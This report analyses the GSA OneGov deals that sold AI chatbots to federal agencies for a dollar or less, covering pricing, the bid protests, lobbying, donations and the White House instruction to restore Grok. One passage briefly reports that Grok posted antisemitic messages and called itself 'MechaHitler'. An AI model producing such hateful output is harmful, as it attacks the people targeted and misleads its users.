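# Vendor influence and political ties in the GSA OneGov AI deals

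## The OneGov AI deals and how they were made

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchasing agreements for the rest of the US government. Starting in August 2025, it announced a series of agreements with AI companies that gave federal agencies ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a dollar or less. Critics say the companies used these deals to win favor with the Trump administration and shape its AI policy, and that some of the officials involved had conflicts of interest. GSA says the deals let agencies try a new technology at low cost, which could be true even if the critics are right.

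The agreements are part of OneGov, a program GSA began in April 2025 to negotiate one government-wide price and set of terms with each technology company. Before that, agencies often bought the same software separately and paid different prices for it. AI is only part of the program. In August 2026, GSA's *OneGov IT* page listed 22 discounts, among them 70% off Adobe's document software and up to 60% off security products from Palo Alto Networks. Agencies get most of these discounts through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's long-term catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. An agency can order under an existing contract instead of negotiating its own.

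The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for wider federal use of AI, and GSA presented the chatbot deals as a way of carrying it out. On August 5, 2025, GSA announced that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were joining the schedule. Josh Gruenbaum, who then headed GSA's contracting arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, added that the agency was looking for models with "freedom from ideological bias", in line with administration policy.

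### The offers and their renewals

OpenAI made the first deal. On August 6, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1, and Gruenbaum invited other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead". Anthropic matched the price within a week, and GSA (2025) extended that offer to Congress and the courts. Google charged 47 cents under an agreement that GSA (2025) described as valid through 2026. In September, GSA (2025) announced a deal with Meta and, three days later, one with Elon Musk's company xAI, which it advertised as having the lowest price and longest term to date. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, followed in November.

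| Company and product | Announced | Opening price | Opening term | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | Aug 6, 2025 | $1 per agency | One year | 50% off usage until Dec 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | Aug 12, 2025 | $1 per agency | Up to one year | 40% off usage until Jan 2029 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | Aug 21, 2025 | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026, as announced | $0.47 until Feb 28, 2027 |
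| Meta, Llama | Sept 22, 2025 | Free | None | Not on GSA's AI price list |
| xAI, Grok | Sept 25, 2025 | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | $0.42 until March 2027 |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | Nov 2025 | $0.25 per agency | Until March 2027, as GSA lists it | $0.25 until March 2027 |

Meta's entry hardly counts as a deal. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) explains that the arrangement needed no procurement negotiations because the Llama models are already freely available. FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026) observes that prices seemed to drop with each deal as the other companies undercut one another. But 58 cents makes no meaningful difference to any agency's budget, so the undercutting makes more sense as publicity than as price competition.

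The $1 price also covered less than the headlines suggested. *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, the sales page of the reseller Carahsoft, listed paid extras alongside the base product, including credits for the advanced models and training packages priced by the number of users. Use of the advanced models was unlimited only for the first 60 days. The offer ended on September 30, 2026 regardless of when an agency joined, so agencies that joined late got less than a full year. For Claude, Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* page limited the $1 price to the Haiku and Sonnet models, which excluded Anthropic's larger Opus models.

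Usage-based pricing has since replaced both $1 offers. Under the agreement that GSA (2026) announced in September, OpenAI gives a 50% discount on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The discount runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028, has no minimum order, and is also open to state, local and tribal governments. MeriTalk (2026) reports that OpenAI also waives its standard license fee of $15 per user per month for these customers. GSA terminated Anthropic's deal but later reinstated the company, with a temporary offer of $1 per user, rather than per agency, that was due to run to the end of October. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that a few days before that date, GSA announced a 40% discount on tokens, again with no minimum order.

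Google has so far kept its opening price. Its offer lapsed on November 15, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports a second extension, to February 28, 2027. GSA's *Buy SI* page (SI stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current term for AI) also gave February 2027 when GSA updated it on November 25.

### How a $1 price reached the catalog

GSA did not sign a new contract with OpenAI or Anthropic to get the $1 price. It changed the price list of a contract it already had with Carahsoft, a large reseller of technology to government. The details are on record because a competitor filed bid protests, which are formal challenges to a federal contract action, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) gives the history for ChatGPT, which went roughly like this:

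1. Carahsoft held a schedule contract with GSA, through which it sells the products of more than 300 other companies.
2. In June 2024, under the Biden administration, GSA added ChatGPT to that contract.
3. A later modification revised the price list, so that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for one year. GSA announced this price on August 6, 2025.
4. An agency that wanted the offer placed an order under Carahsoft's contract.

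Claude went through the same process much faster. GAO's companion decision, also titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), records that GSA added Claude to Carahsoft's contract in July 2025 and cut the price to $1 in a further modification.

GSA presented ChatGPT as an addition to the schedule on August 5, 2025, but agencies had been able to buy it through Carahsoft since June 2024. Its place in the catalog was therefore not a favor from the Trump administration, though OpenAI did get a new price and a great deal of publicity in August 2025.

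GSA ran no new competition for the $1 prices. The schedule can hold any number of rival products, so OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to compete for a single government-wide slot. GSA maintains that competition still takes place when agencies order under OneGov, because they must follow the usual rules, obtain quotes and document their choice. That is a real safeguard in principle, but it is hard to see what quote a smaller company could submit against $1. Unlike the other vendors, Perplexity did not go through a reseller. According to FedScoop, it was the first AI platform to put its product on the schedule through a direct agreement with GSA.

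### Ask Sage's protest

The use of an existing contract decided the main legal challenge to the deals. Ask Sage, a small company that also sells its generative AI platform to agencies through Carahsoft's contract, protested both the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on August 15, 2025. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, explained the objections in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

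Chaillan argued that the government must pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalog or the market, and that a $1 license for unlimited users has no basis in either. Ask Sage also complained that the agreements covered one year and left prices for later years blank, so agencies would come to depend on a product before they knew its cost, and competitors would later be shut out. It further objected that GSA had used a reseller when OneGov was supposed to mean dealing directly with manufacturers. GSA largely concedes this, and calls the use of resellers an intentional transition period.

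The security objection had some substance when Ask Sage made it, at least for ChatGPT. OpenAI was not then on the list of products authorized by FedRAMP, the government's security review program for cloud services. ChatGPT Enterprise received a "Low" authorization in early 2026, months after GSA had begun offering it to every agency. Ask Sage relied on export-control rules instead to object to Claude, which GSA advertised as supporting work at the "High" level.

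GAO dismissed both protests on December 18, 2025, without ruling on their merits. GAO hears protests over the award of contracts, but Ask Sage was challenging a change to a contract that GSA had awarded long before. GAO treats such changes as contract administration, which it does not review. It makes an exception for changes that go beyond the scope of the original contract, because agencies could otherwise use modifications to avoid competition. Ask Sage tried to invoke this exception, but only an "interested party" may do so, meaning an actual or prospective bidder for the contract itself, and Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. Ask Sage argued that it competed with OpenAI and Anthropic in the same sales channel. GAO acknowledged that the cheap offers might hurt Ask Sage's sales but held that this was not the direct economic interest the rules require.

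The dismissals therefore leave the legality of the $1 prices open. They also reveal a gap, because the suppliers most exposed to competition from a nearly free product on a reseller's contract cannot bring this complaint. In Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, Chaillan blames "exploitative loopholes", which suggests that somebody chose this route to escape review. Nothing in the two decisions supports that. Carahsoft was already selling ChatGPT under the same contract in 2024, so changing its price list was the obvious way to change the price.

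### The commercial explanation

The most obvious reason to sell software for a dollar is to earn the money back later. Procurement law calls this buying-in, which means offering a price below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss through contract changes or follow-on sales. The Federal Acquisition Regulation warns against it. Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, applied the idea to OneGov in a March 2026 paper. In the passages that FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes, she argues that the nominal price makes the transaction "sound exciting and low risk", while the real costs, dependence on the tool and a weaker bargaining position at renewal, come later.

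Before the deal, ChatGPT Enterprise cost agencies $191 per user per year on the schedule, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, and one with 5,000 users $955,000. Under the offer, each paid $1. Ordinary commercial prices were higher than the schedule price. *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025), summarizing Ask Sage's case, gives a range of $20 to $35 per user per month, or $240,000 to $420,000 a year for 1,000 users.

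Suppose the agency with 1,000 users likes the tool and goes back to paying $191 per user in the second year. Over two years it will have paid $191,001, about half the old price. That discount is smaller than the one Adobe gives under the same program. The $1 price therefore looks much less strange over two or three years, if the customer stays.

Tillipman argues that customers stay with a product out of habit, even without technical barriers to leaving. Agencies could move to another chatbot, but their staff will have built routines around the one they have, and most people put up with a tool to avoid migrating. She told a webinar audience that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it. Mike Horton, formerly the Department of Transportation's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that the price could go from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute"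 once agencies had built their workflows on the product.

Tillipman warned that the agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal", yet OpenAI and Anthropic both renewed for more than two years at large discounts, with no minimum spend. But an agency that paid a flat $1 now pays for every use, and Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that such costs are hard to predict. The companies also still set the list prices to which the percentage discounts apply, and GSA's announcement of the OpenAI renewal mentions no cap on that company's list price. Nearly free entry followed by paid use is consistent with buying-in, but cost figures from the companies would be needed to tell whether either is recovering a loss.

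Companies also made offers like these before the current administration. ProPublica compares the OneGov prices with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered government customers under President Biden. If companies offer federal agencies giveaways under either party, the low price alone is poor evidence of a political bargain with the current administration.

### GSA's defense

GSA responds to the lock-in argument by saying that the deals were meant to give agencies cheap trials. Laura Stanton, acting commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, said in the GSA announcement of the OpenAI renewal that agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Lawrence Hale, another GSA official, told FedScoop that the agency had deliberately set time limits on the early deals and would look at demand and performance before deciding what to do next. Emily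 Murphy, who once ran GSA, disputed the idea of hidden costs, saying that an agency that paid full price for a license would also have to pay for integration and maintenance.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under these offers, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to a GSA official quoted by FedScoop. These figures don't show how many people used the tools, but the orders are decent evidence that agencies wanted the tools at that price.

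GSA puts OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion and attributes roughly $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements covering some 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 per employee, roughly twice the former price of a year of ChatGPT Enterprise on the schedule. The difference might be because some employees have access to several products, but the announcement does not give the baseline for the savings. If GSA used earlier prices, it also assumed that agencies would have bought millions of licenses at those prices, which is doubtful.

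### Goodwill, influence and conflicts of interest

None of this rules out a political motive, since a company can want both future revenue and a grateful administration. But critics tend to treat three claims as one, even though they need different evidence.

One possible explanation is that the deals won the vendors goodwill. They gave the White House a savings figure and a series of headlines, and the chief executives joined in the publicity. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company was proud to be "delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan". Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, read the xAI deal as a possible sign that Musk and Trump were making up after their feud. Tone and timing are weak evidence, because vendors flatter customers all the time. Records of direct contact, such as an email from Altman to GSA and a White House instruction on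 Grok, are more relevant. GSA's termination of Anthropic's deal counts against the goodwill explanation, since the $1 price evidently did not keep that company in favor.

To show that the deals gave vendors influence over policy, one would have to identify a decision that would have been different without them. FedScoop reports that the deals followed a months-long push by technology executives to influence policy by getting closer to the White House, but it names no rule that changed as a result. Shadid's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* suggests a slower route, in which firms use cheap pilots to get inside agencies and later gain both revenue and a hand in setting standards. That could happen without any favors if agencies that depend on a product write rules the product can meet.

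The conflict-of-interest claim concerns officials, regardless of what the companies wanted. An official who worked without written permission on a deal that affected his or her own finances would have a conflict even if the government got an excellent price. A company could also win goodwill and influence through officials who owned none of its stock. The conflict-of-interest complaints center on xAI, whose founder worked in the administration until about four months before the Grok deal.

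## OpenAI's approach to the administration, and the AI companies' lobbying

The earliest known step toward the first $1 deal is an email Sam Altman sent to GSA's leaders on May 15, 2025, shortly after traveling to the Middle East with President Trump. Wired obtained the correspondence and reported on it that August. OpenAI met with GSA on May 21 and offered to help with procurement reform. GSA announced the $1 price on August 6, eleven weeks after the meeting.

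The emails are good evidence that OpenAI had access. Most software vendors could not expect a meeting within a week of writing to an agency's leaders. But xAI also had meetings with GSA, and OpenAI had been received warmly in Washington before Altman wrote. In March 2025 Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called the administration "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Wired did not report a message connecting OpenAI's low price to a favor, which would be needed to show that the company traded one for the other.

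The offer to help with procurement reform is more interesting than the Middle East trip, because a company that helps rewrite purchasing rules can shape them in its favor. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for quicker ways for agencies to buy from AI labs. But agencies often consult vendors about purchasing rules, as GSA later did with its AI contract clause. The $1 deal also required no reform, because it only changed the price on an existing contract.

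### The gift objection and OpenAI's stated aims

GSA workers told Wired that the offer was unusual and called it a gift. That is a more serious charge than calling it cheap, because a gift, unlike a discount with written terms, can leave the recipient feeling obliged to return the favor in some unwritten way. The deal was formally a sale, since each agency placed an order and paid, but the price was one dollar for thousands of users, and the workers presumably knew what vendors normally charge.

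Anthropic and Google soon made similar offers. All three companies may have meant their offers as gifts to the administration, but it seems at least as likely that none wanted a rival's chatbot to be the only one in federal offices. It is also not unusual for a vendor to make the first move. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) lists "vendor-driven" buying among the ways the government acquires AI, alongside buying that agencies direct themselves.

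Bloomberg asked GSA's Josh Gruenbaum whether the price would win OpenAI future loyalty from the administration. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Enterprise to the executive branch workforce for $1*, Gruenbaum replied that no agency would have to renew after the first year and called the arrangement "almost like it's a trial run". An agency's freedom to drop ChatGPT does limit its dependence on the product, but that doesn't answer the question about loyalty, because the White House could be grateful to OpenAI whether or not anyone renewed.

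Senators had already raised the problem of dependence two weeks before the deal, in a letter of July 22, 2025, published by Senator Schatz's office (2025). They asked GSA and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, about AI.gov, a planned website that press reports suggested would connect agencies to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked whether any vendor had offered a "free trial" or promotional access and, if so, what GSA had done to avoid "long-term dependence on the vendor's product". They also asked whether GSA would pay by usage or by the number of users. The letter was about AI.gov, not OneGov, but it means GSA knew of the concern when it announced a nearly free year of ChatGPT.

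OpenAI describes its aims as public-spirited. *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) argued that public servants "should help shape how AI is used", and that giving them good tools was the best way to achieve this. It cited a pilot in Pennsylvania, where state employees using ChatGPT saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, and another in North Carolina's treasury department, where 85% of participants reported a positive experience. Such results explain why an agency would want ChatGPT, but commercial motives better explain why OpenAI would nearly give it away. In August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had more than 1 million users across federal, state and local governments, and its usage-based pricing took effect less than two months later.

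OpenAI also wrote that the deal delivered on "a core pillar" of the AI Action Plan, but this praise does not set it apart, because everyone involved wrote in the same style. In its own release, GSA (2025) described the partnership as directly supporting the plan, and its acting administrator, Michael Rigas, credited the Trump administration with promoting AI in government. In the GSA (2025) announcement of Perplexity's deal, the company's Jerry Ma said the administration "has made clear that agencies should have the best of American AI". Altman mentioned the plan again in the GSA release on the 2026 renewal.

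### Donations by OpenAI's leaders

Campaign Legal Center argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry began spending heavily on Trump's incoming administration in late 2024, got clear "returns" in policy influence, and then turned to Congress. The center campaigns for tighter limits on political spending, so it is not neutral, but the donations themselves are not in dispute. Most of the money linked to OpenAI came from its leaders rather than the company.

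Altman announced a $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund in December 2024. "President Trump will lead our country into the age of A.I.", he said in a statement quoted in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump*. According to the Brennan Center, this was his largest direct political contribution up to then. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company that Altman cofounded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it stays independent of candidates). Altman later gave the legal maximum to several Republican members of Congress who had supported the industry's policy goals.

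On January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration, Trump unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data center project led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, notes that the White House invited OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to the event. OpenAI therefore had a prominent joint project with the president more than six months before its $1 ChatGPT deal with the GSA. Any explanation of the company's good standing in Washington has to take Stargate into account, since it was vastly larger than the GSA deal.

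Brockman made the largest donation. He and his wife, Anna, gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in September 2025, according to the Brennan Center. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) puts this at about a quarter of what the committee raised in the second half of that year. The gift came a month after GSA announced the $1 price, so it could have helped OpenAI win that deal only if somebody had promised it in advance. But it could have bought goodwill for later decisions, and OpenAI had a stake in many of them.

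Brockman has said his donations are meant to shape AI policy and have nothing to do with party loyalty, according to longform.social's summary of a Wired interview. His record supports the claim about party loyalty. Before 2025 his largest donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and he has also given at least $50 million to Leading the Future, a bipartisan super PAC that opposes candidates it considers hostile to AI. But critics accuse him of paying to shape AI policy, and his explanation largely concedes that.

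Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The total combines corporate and personal money, and includes money from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The groups aim to elect sympathetic members of Congress, who had no role in GSA's price negotiations, so the donations are much better evidence of the industry's plans for legislation than of how OpenAI got its deal.

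### Lobbying by the companies

Lobbying spending is easier to attribute, because companies pay for it themselves and must disclose it every quarter. The 2024 figures below are from PowerMap (2026), a website that cites Senate filings. The 2026 figures are from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The early 2025 figures were calculated from the growth given in that summary.

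| Company | All of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | Roughly $1.2 million | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | $0.72 million | Roughly $1.3 million | $3.53 million |
| Google | $13.1 million | Roughly $6.5 million | About $6.5 million |

Google spent the most throughout, but its spending hardly changed. It spent $3.6 million in the third quarter of 2025, when it made its 47-cent offer, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $3.57 million in the second quarter of 2026. Its lobbying spending therefore shows no sign that the OneGov deal was part of a new push for influence.

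Anthropic's lobbying spending rose fastest. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that it spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first six months of 2026. It outspent OpenAI in both quarters of that period. Yet GSA terminated Anthropic's deal, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline for a time. Anthropic's higher spending did not get it better treatment than OpenAI. Companies probably also spend more because they are in trouble, so comparing budgets is a poor way to judge who has influence.

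xAI is hard to place in this comparison. A list from the advocacy group Tech Oversight for the first quarter of 2026 includes $190,000 for X, Musk's social network, but has no entry for xAI. SpaceX now owns xAI, so some lobbying on Grok's behalf might appear under another company's name. In any case, Musk hardly needed a lobbyist to reach the White House while he was working there.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO points out that some of the companies favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was too sweeping when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

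The subjects of the lobbying are more useful here than the totals. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic disclosed lobbying on Defense Department procurement, and its lobbyists met officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. OpenAI's disclosed subjects included copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Axios' account of the filings does not mention GSA for either company, but this is weak evidence that they did not contact GSA. The forms list the agencies that a company's lobbyists contacted, so an email from a chief executive who is not a registered lobbyist need not appear. Altman's message to GSA, for example, could matter more than a quarter's worth of disclosed meetings and still not appear in the filings.

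### What OpenAI asked for and what it got

Comparing what OpenAI wanted with what the government did is a better test of influence. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a 15-page submission on the coming AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025). It was one of 8,755 comments (Mintz, 2025). The plan followed on July 23, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces its text. Just Security's comparison of the submissions shows who else wanted similar things.

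| Subject | OpenAI's request | The July plan | Others with similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Federal law to override some state rules for companies in a voluntary partnership | Agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding funds | Google, Business Roundtable |
| Copyright | Support for training on copyrighted works as "fair use" | No matching measure | Google, MITRE |
| Data centers | Special zones with faster permits | Faster permits | Anthropic, Google |
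| Exports | More sales to friendly countries, strict controls on China | More exports to allies, tighter limits on "countries of concern" | Google on sales, Anthropic on controls |
| Federal purchasing | Quicker and more direct buying from AI labs | A GSA "procurement toolbox" with a choice of models | Anthropic, Google |

The AI Action Plan gave OpenAI a mixed result. OpenAI had devoted a section to copyright, warning that without fair use the race with China was "effectively over", and the plan did nothing about it. On state laws, OpenAI got something much weaker than it wanted. It had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress, and the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation before the plan came out, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The plan also required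 the government to contract only with developers whose models are free from "top-down ideological bias", which OpenAI had not requested.

The closest matches were on permits and federal purchasing. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* describes faster permits for data centers, chip factories and energy infrastructure. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) welcomed a further Energy Department move to streamline approval of energy projects. On purchasing, Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) lists the GSA toolbox and a program for agencies to share AI experts. The toolbox was meant to let any agency "easily choose among multiple models", according to the plan, as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic AI models added to government purchasing system*. Two weeks after the plan's release, GSA announced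 that it had added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its purchasing schedule.

The plan's timing doesn't rule out that OpenAI received some of this in return for the $1 deal. The plan came out two weeks before the deal was announced, and a favor granted before a payment is not a return on it unless the two sides agreed on the payment beforehand. But the plan also came out more than two months after Altman's email, so OpenAI could in principle have offered cheap ChatGPT in May and received its reward in July. OpenAI made its requests in March, before either date, so they don't settle the matter.

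The stronger reason for doubt is that OpenAI's competitors got the same things. If OpenAI offered its discount to get the procurement toolbox, it gained no advantage over Anthropic and Google, which could use the toolbox too. Most of the submissions included complaints that federal agencies were slow to adopt AI, and Anthropic went further than OpenAI by proposing a government-wide audit to find every task that AI could assist with. The administration also had its own reasons to agree, since Trump had signed an executive order in January 2025 that made American dominance in AI official policy. With so much support for federal AI adoption, the plan would probably have backed it even if OpenAI had never offered a discount.

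It would be real evidence of a trade if officials had resisted a change that only OpenAI wanted, then agreed to it soon after the $1 offer. OpenAI's request for a faster route through the FedRAMP security review comes closest to this. OpenAI complained that approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial world, and proposed a quicker path based on fixed criteria. One criterion was a "first-party AI model" ranked in the top 20 on a recognized evaluation, which would have favored OpenAI over companies that build on other developers' models. OpenAI also suggested temporary waivers.

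GSA introduced faster reviews for AI products, based on its own criteria. The policy resembled OpenAI's request, but a competitor was among the first to benefit. By November 2025, Perplexity was one of only two AI services that had qualified for priority, and GSA credited a FedRAMP pilot program with speeding up Perplexity's deal. ChatGPT Enterprise still had no authorization. OpenAI also wanted direct purchasing, which took even longer. The first of its two OneGov deals, the $1 offer, went through a reseller. GSA advertised only the second, a renewal that took effect in October 2026, as available directly from the company.

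This evidence does not rule out influence by the industry as a whole. Requests shared by every company are weak evidence that one company's deal secured what it asked for, but they are what one would expect if the companies had collective influence, which is closer to what Campaign Legal Center alleges. The permits and the export policy were valuable to all of them, and donations and lobbying may have helped secure both. The $1 deals would have been an odd way to obtain these benefits, though, because a company that wanted only a friendlier AI policy could have let its competitors give their products away and benefited from the same policy.

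## Grok, Elon Musk and the conflict-of-interest complaints

xAI got its OneGov deal later than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and only after the White House intervened on its behalf. Grok is therefore the best case for critics who think politics influenced the deals. The evidence of the intervention is strong, but the reason for it is still unknown.

### Grok's removal and return

GSA employees met xAI representatives on June 4, 2025, without Musk, according to a source cited in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. FedScoop also found an xAI service agreement on Carahsoft's website labeled "GSA Approved 6.26.25". If that label is accurate, GSA approved xAI's terms about three weeks after the meeting.

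On July 8, Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made conspiratorial remarks about people with Jewish last names. xAI apologized and blamed a software update. Less than a week later, the company announced a $200 million Defense Department contract and a product called Grok for Government, which it said every federal agency could buy through GSA.

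GSA then left Grok out of the August 5 additions to the schedule. Later that month, it launched USAi, a platform that gives federal workers access to several companies' models, without Grok. Carahsoft stopped listing xAI's federal offering on its website. Wired reported that GSA had planned an xAI deal like the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that two sources believed the agency dropped the plan because of the antisemitic posts.

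Musk's break with Trump is another possible reason. Musk spent more than $250 million in 2024 to help elect Trump and other Republicans, then led the Department of Government Efficiency until the end of May 2025. In early June they fell out publicly over the president's spending bill. But the approval date on the Carahsoft file is about three weeks later, so the feud alone did not stop GSA from working with xAI. The posts fit the timing better, although Musk's announcement of a new political party in early July may also have contributed.

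GSA did not confirm either explanation. It told FedScoop that a model's absence did not mean "exclusion or a final determination" and that it was treating all companies equally. Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, said in August that his staff still had to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together before going to a safety board.

Later that month, GSA's Josh Gruenbaum wrote to his staff, "Team: Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". Wired obtained the emails, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes them. Gruenbaum wanted "all of their products we had previously (3 & 4)" and asked someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. Carahsoft's contract changed the following week, and by that Friday agencies could buy both models on GSA Advantage, the government's online marketplace. GSA announced the 42-cent OneGov deal on September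 25.

### What the email proves

Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's contracting arm, told his staff in an email that the White House wanted Grok back quickly. The email also shows that GSA had offered Grok before and then stopped. No similar instruction has come to light for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Sam Altman's email to GSA was an ordinary vendor's approach, but it is much less normal for the White House to tell a purchasing agency to restore a particular vendor.

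The email is still secondhand evidence of what the White House wanted. Gruenbaum didn't say who gave the instruction, so it could have come from the president, a senior adviser or a junior aide. He might also have exaggerated to make his staff hurry.

He gave no reason either. The White House may have been doing Musk a favor as his relationship with Trump improved. It may also have wanted every major American model in the catalog, which would fit the AI Action Plan's promise of a choice among models. Or somebody there may have thought GSA had treated xAI unfairly by withdrawing products it had already approved. GSA's termination of Anthropic's deal counts somewhat against the full-catalog explanation, but it happened months later and over a different dispute.

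The email concerned only the schedule listing. Engadget noted that the reporting gave no details about pricing or discounts, and the OneGov deal came about a month later. The White House may have asked for that deal too. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had OneGov deals by then, so once Grok was back on the schedule, xAI could probably have got similar terms without further help.

It is also unclear whether the instruction cut short GSA's safety checks. Whitman had described the evaluation as unfinished that same month, but he meant the evaluation of models for GSA's own platform, which is separate from the schedule. In September, a GSA official told FedScoop that the agency's safety team had tested Grok 4 and found it met the guidelines. Without the test records, outsiders can't tell whether the team reached that conclusion before or after Gruenbaum's email.

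### Musk, GSA staff and the conflict-of-interest rule

The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know affects their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer count too. A purchasing agreement with a named company is clearly a particular matter, while a broad policy that affects many industries usually isn't. The law also applies to special government employees, temporary officials who may keep outside jobs. The appointing official can waive the rule in writing after finding the financial interest too small to be likely to affect the person's work.

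Musk would have broken this law if he had helped arrange a GSA purchase from xAI while he was a government official and had no waiver. But he left government days before the June 4 meeting and did not attend it. xAI may have contacted GSA earlier, and Musk had just spent four months cutting federal agencies, so he probably did not need to attend to have influence. However, there is no public evidence that he used his position this way, and former officials are allowed to own companies that sell to the government.

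xAI had the same commercial motive as its competitors. It promised engineers to help agencies set up Grok, and in its announcement GSA described an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits.

Musk was warmer toward Trump personally than the other vendors were. "Thanks to President Trump and his administration, xAI's frontier AI is now unlocked", he said in GSA's release, and he looked forward to "continuing to work" with the president. His statement suggests that the two had at least stopped fighting, but it doesn't show whether their reconciliation led to the deal or the deal helped them reconcile. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, complained that Trump had opened every agency to the AI of his "former best friend". Their falling-out makes favoritism a less obvious explanation for the deal, unless Trump wanted Musk back as an ally.

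GSA's own staff could also have a conflict. Thomas Shedd, who ran the agency's Technology Transformation Services, had been an engineer at Tesla, and his group had discussed Grok on a public coding page. But a past job at Tesla is not a financial interest in xAI, a separate company, and there is no public evidence that Shedd took part in the decision to list Grok. Gruenbaum came from the private equity firm KKR.

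In July 2025, two Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch, asked GSA for the names and financial disclosures of everyone at the agency who was evaluating xAI's models, according to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*. They also requested GSA's communications with xAI and the Defense Department, and the full history of the coding page, which was removed from public view after FedScoop asked about it. They objected that fast adoption of Grok would benefit Musk financially, but they did not identify an official with a stake in xAI. No reply from GSA appears to be public, and Garcia and Lynch could not compel one as members of the minority party.

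### The letters about Grok

Critics wrote several more letters about Grok, but only two of the main ones are about the OneGov deal.

| Date | From | To | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Jewish House Democrats | Defense Secretary | The Pentagon's $200 million contract |
| July 2025 | House Oversight Democrats | GSA | GSA's work with Grok, before the OneGov deal |
| Aug 28, 2025 | Public Citizen and others | White House budget office | All federal use, before the OneGov deal |
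| Oct 29, 2025 | Public Citizen and others | White House budget office | The OneGov deal |
| Feb 2, 2026 | Public Citizen and others | White House budget office | The OneGov deal and sexualized images |
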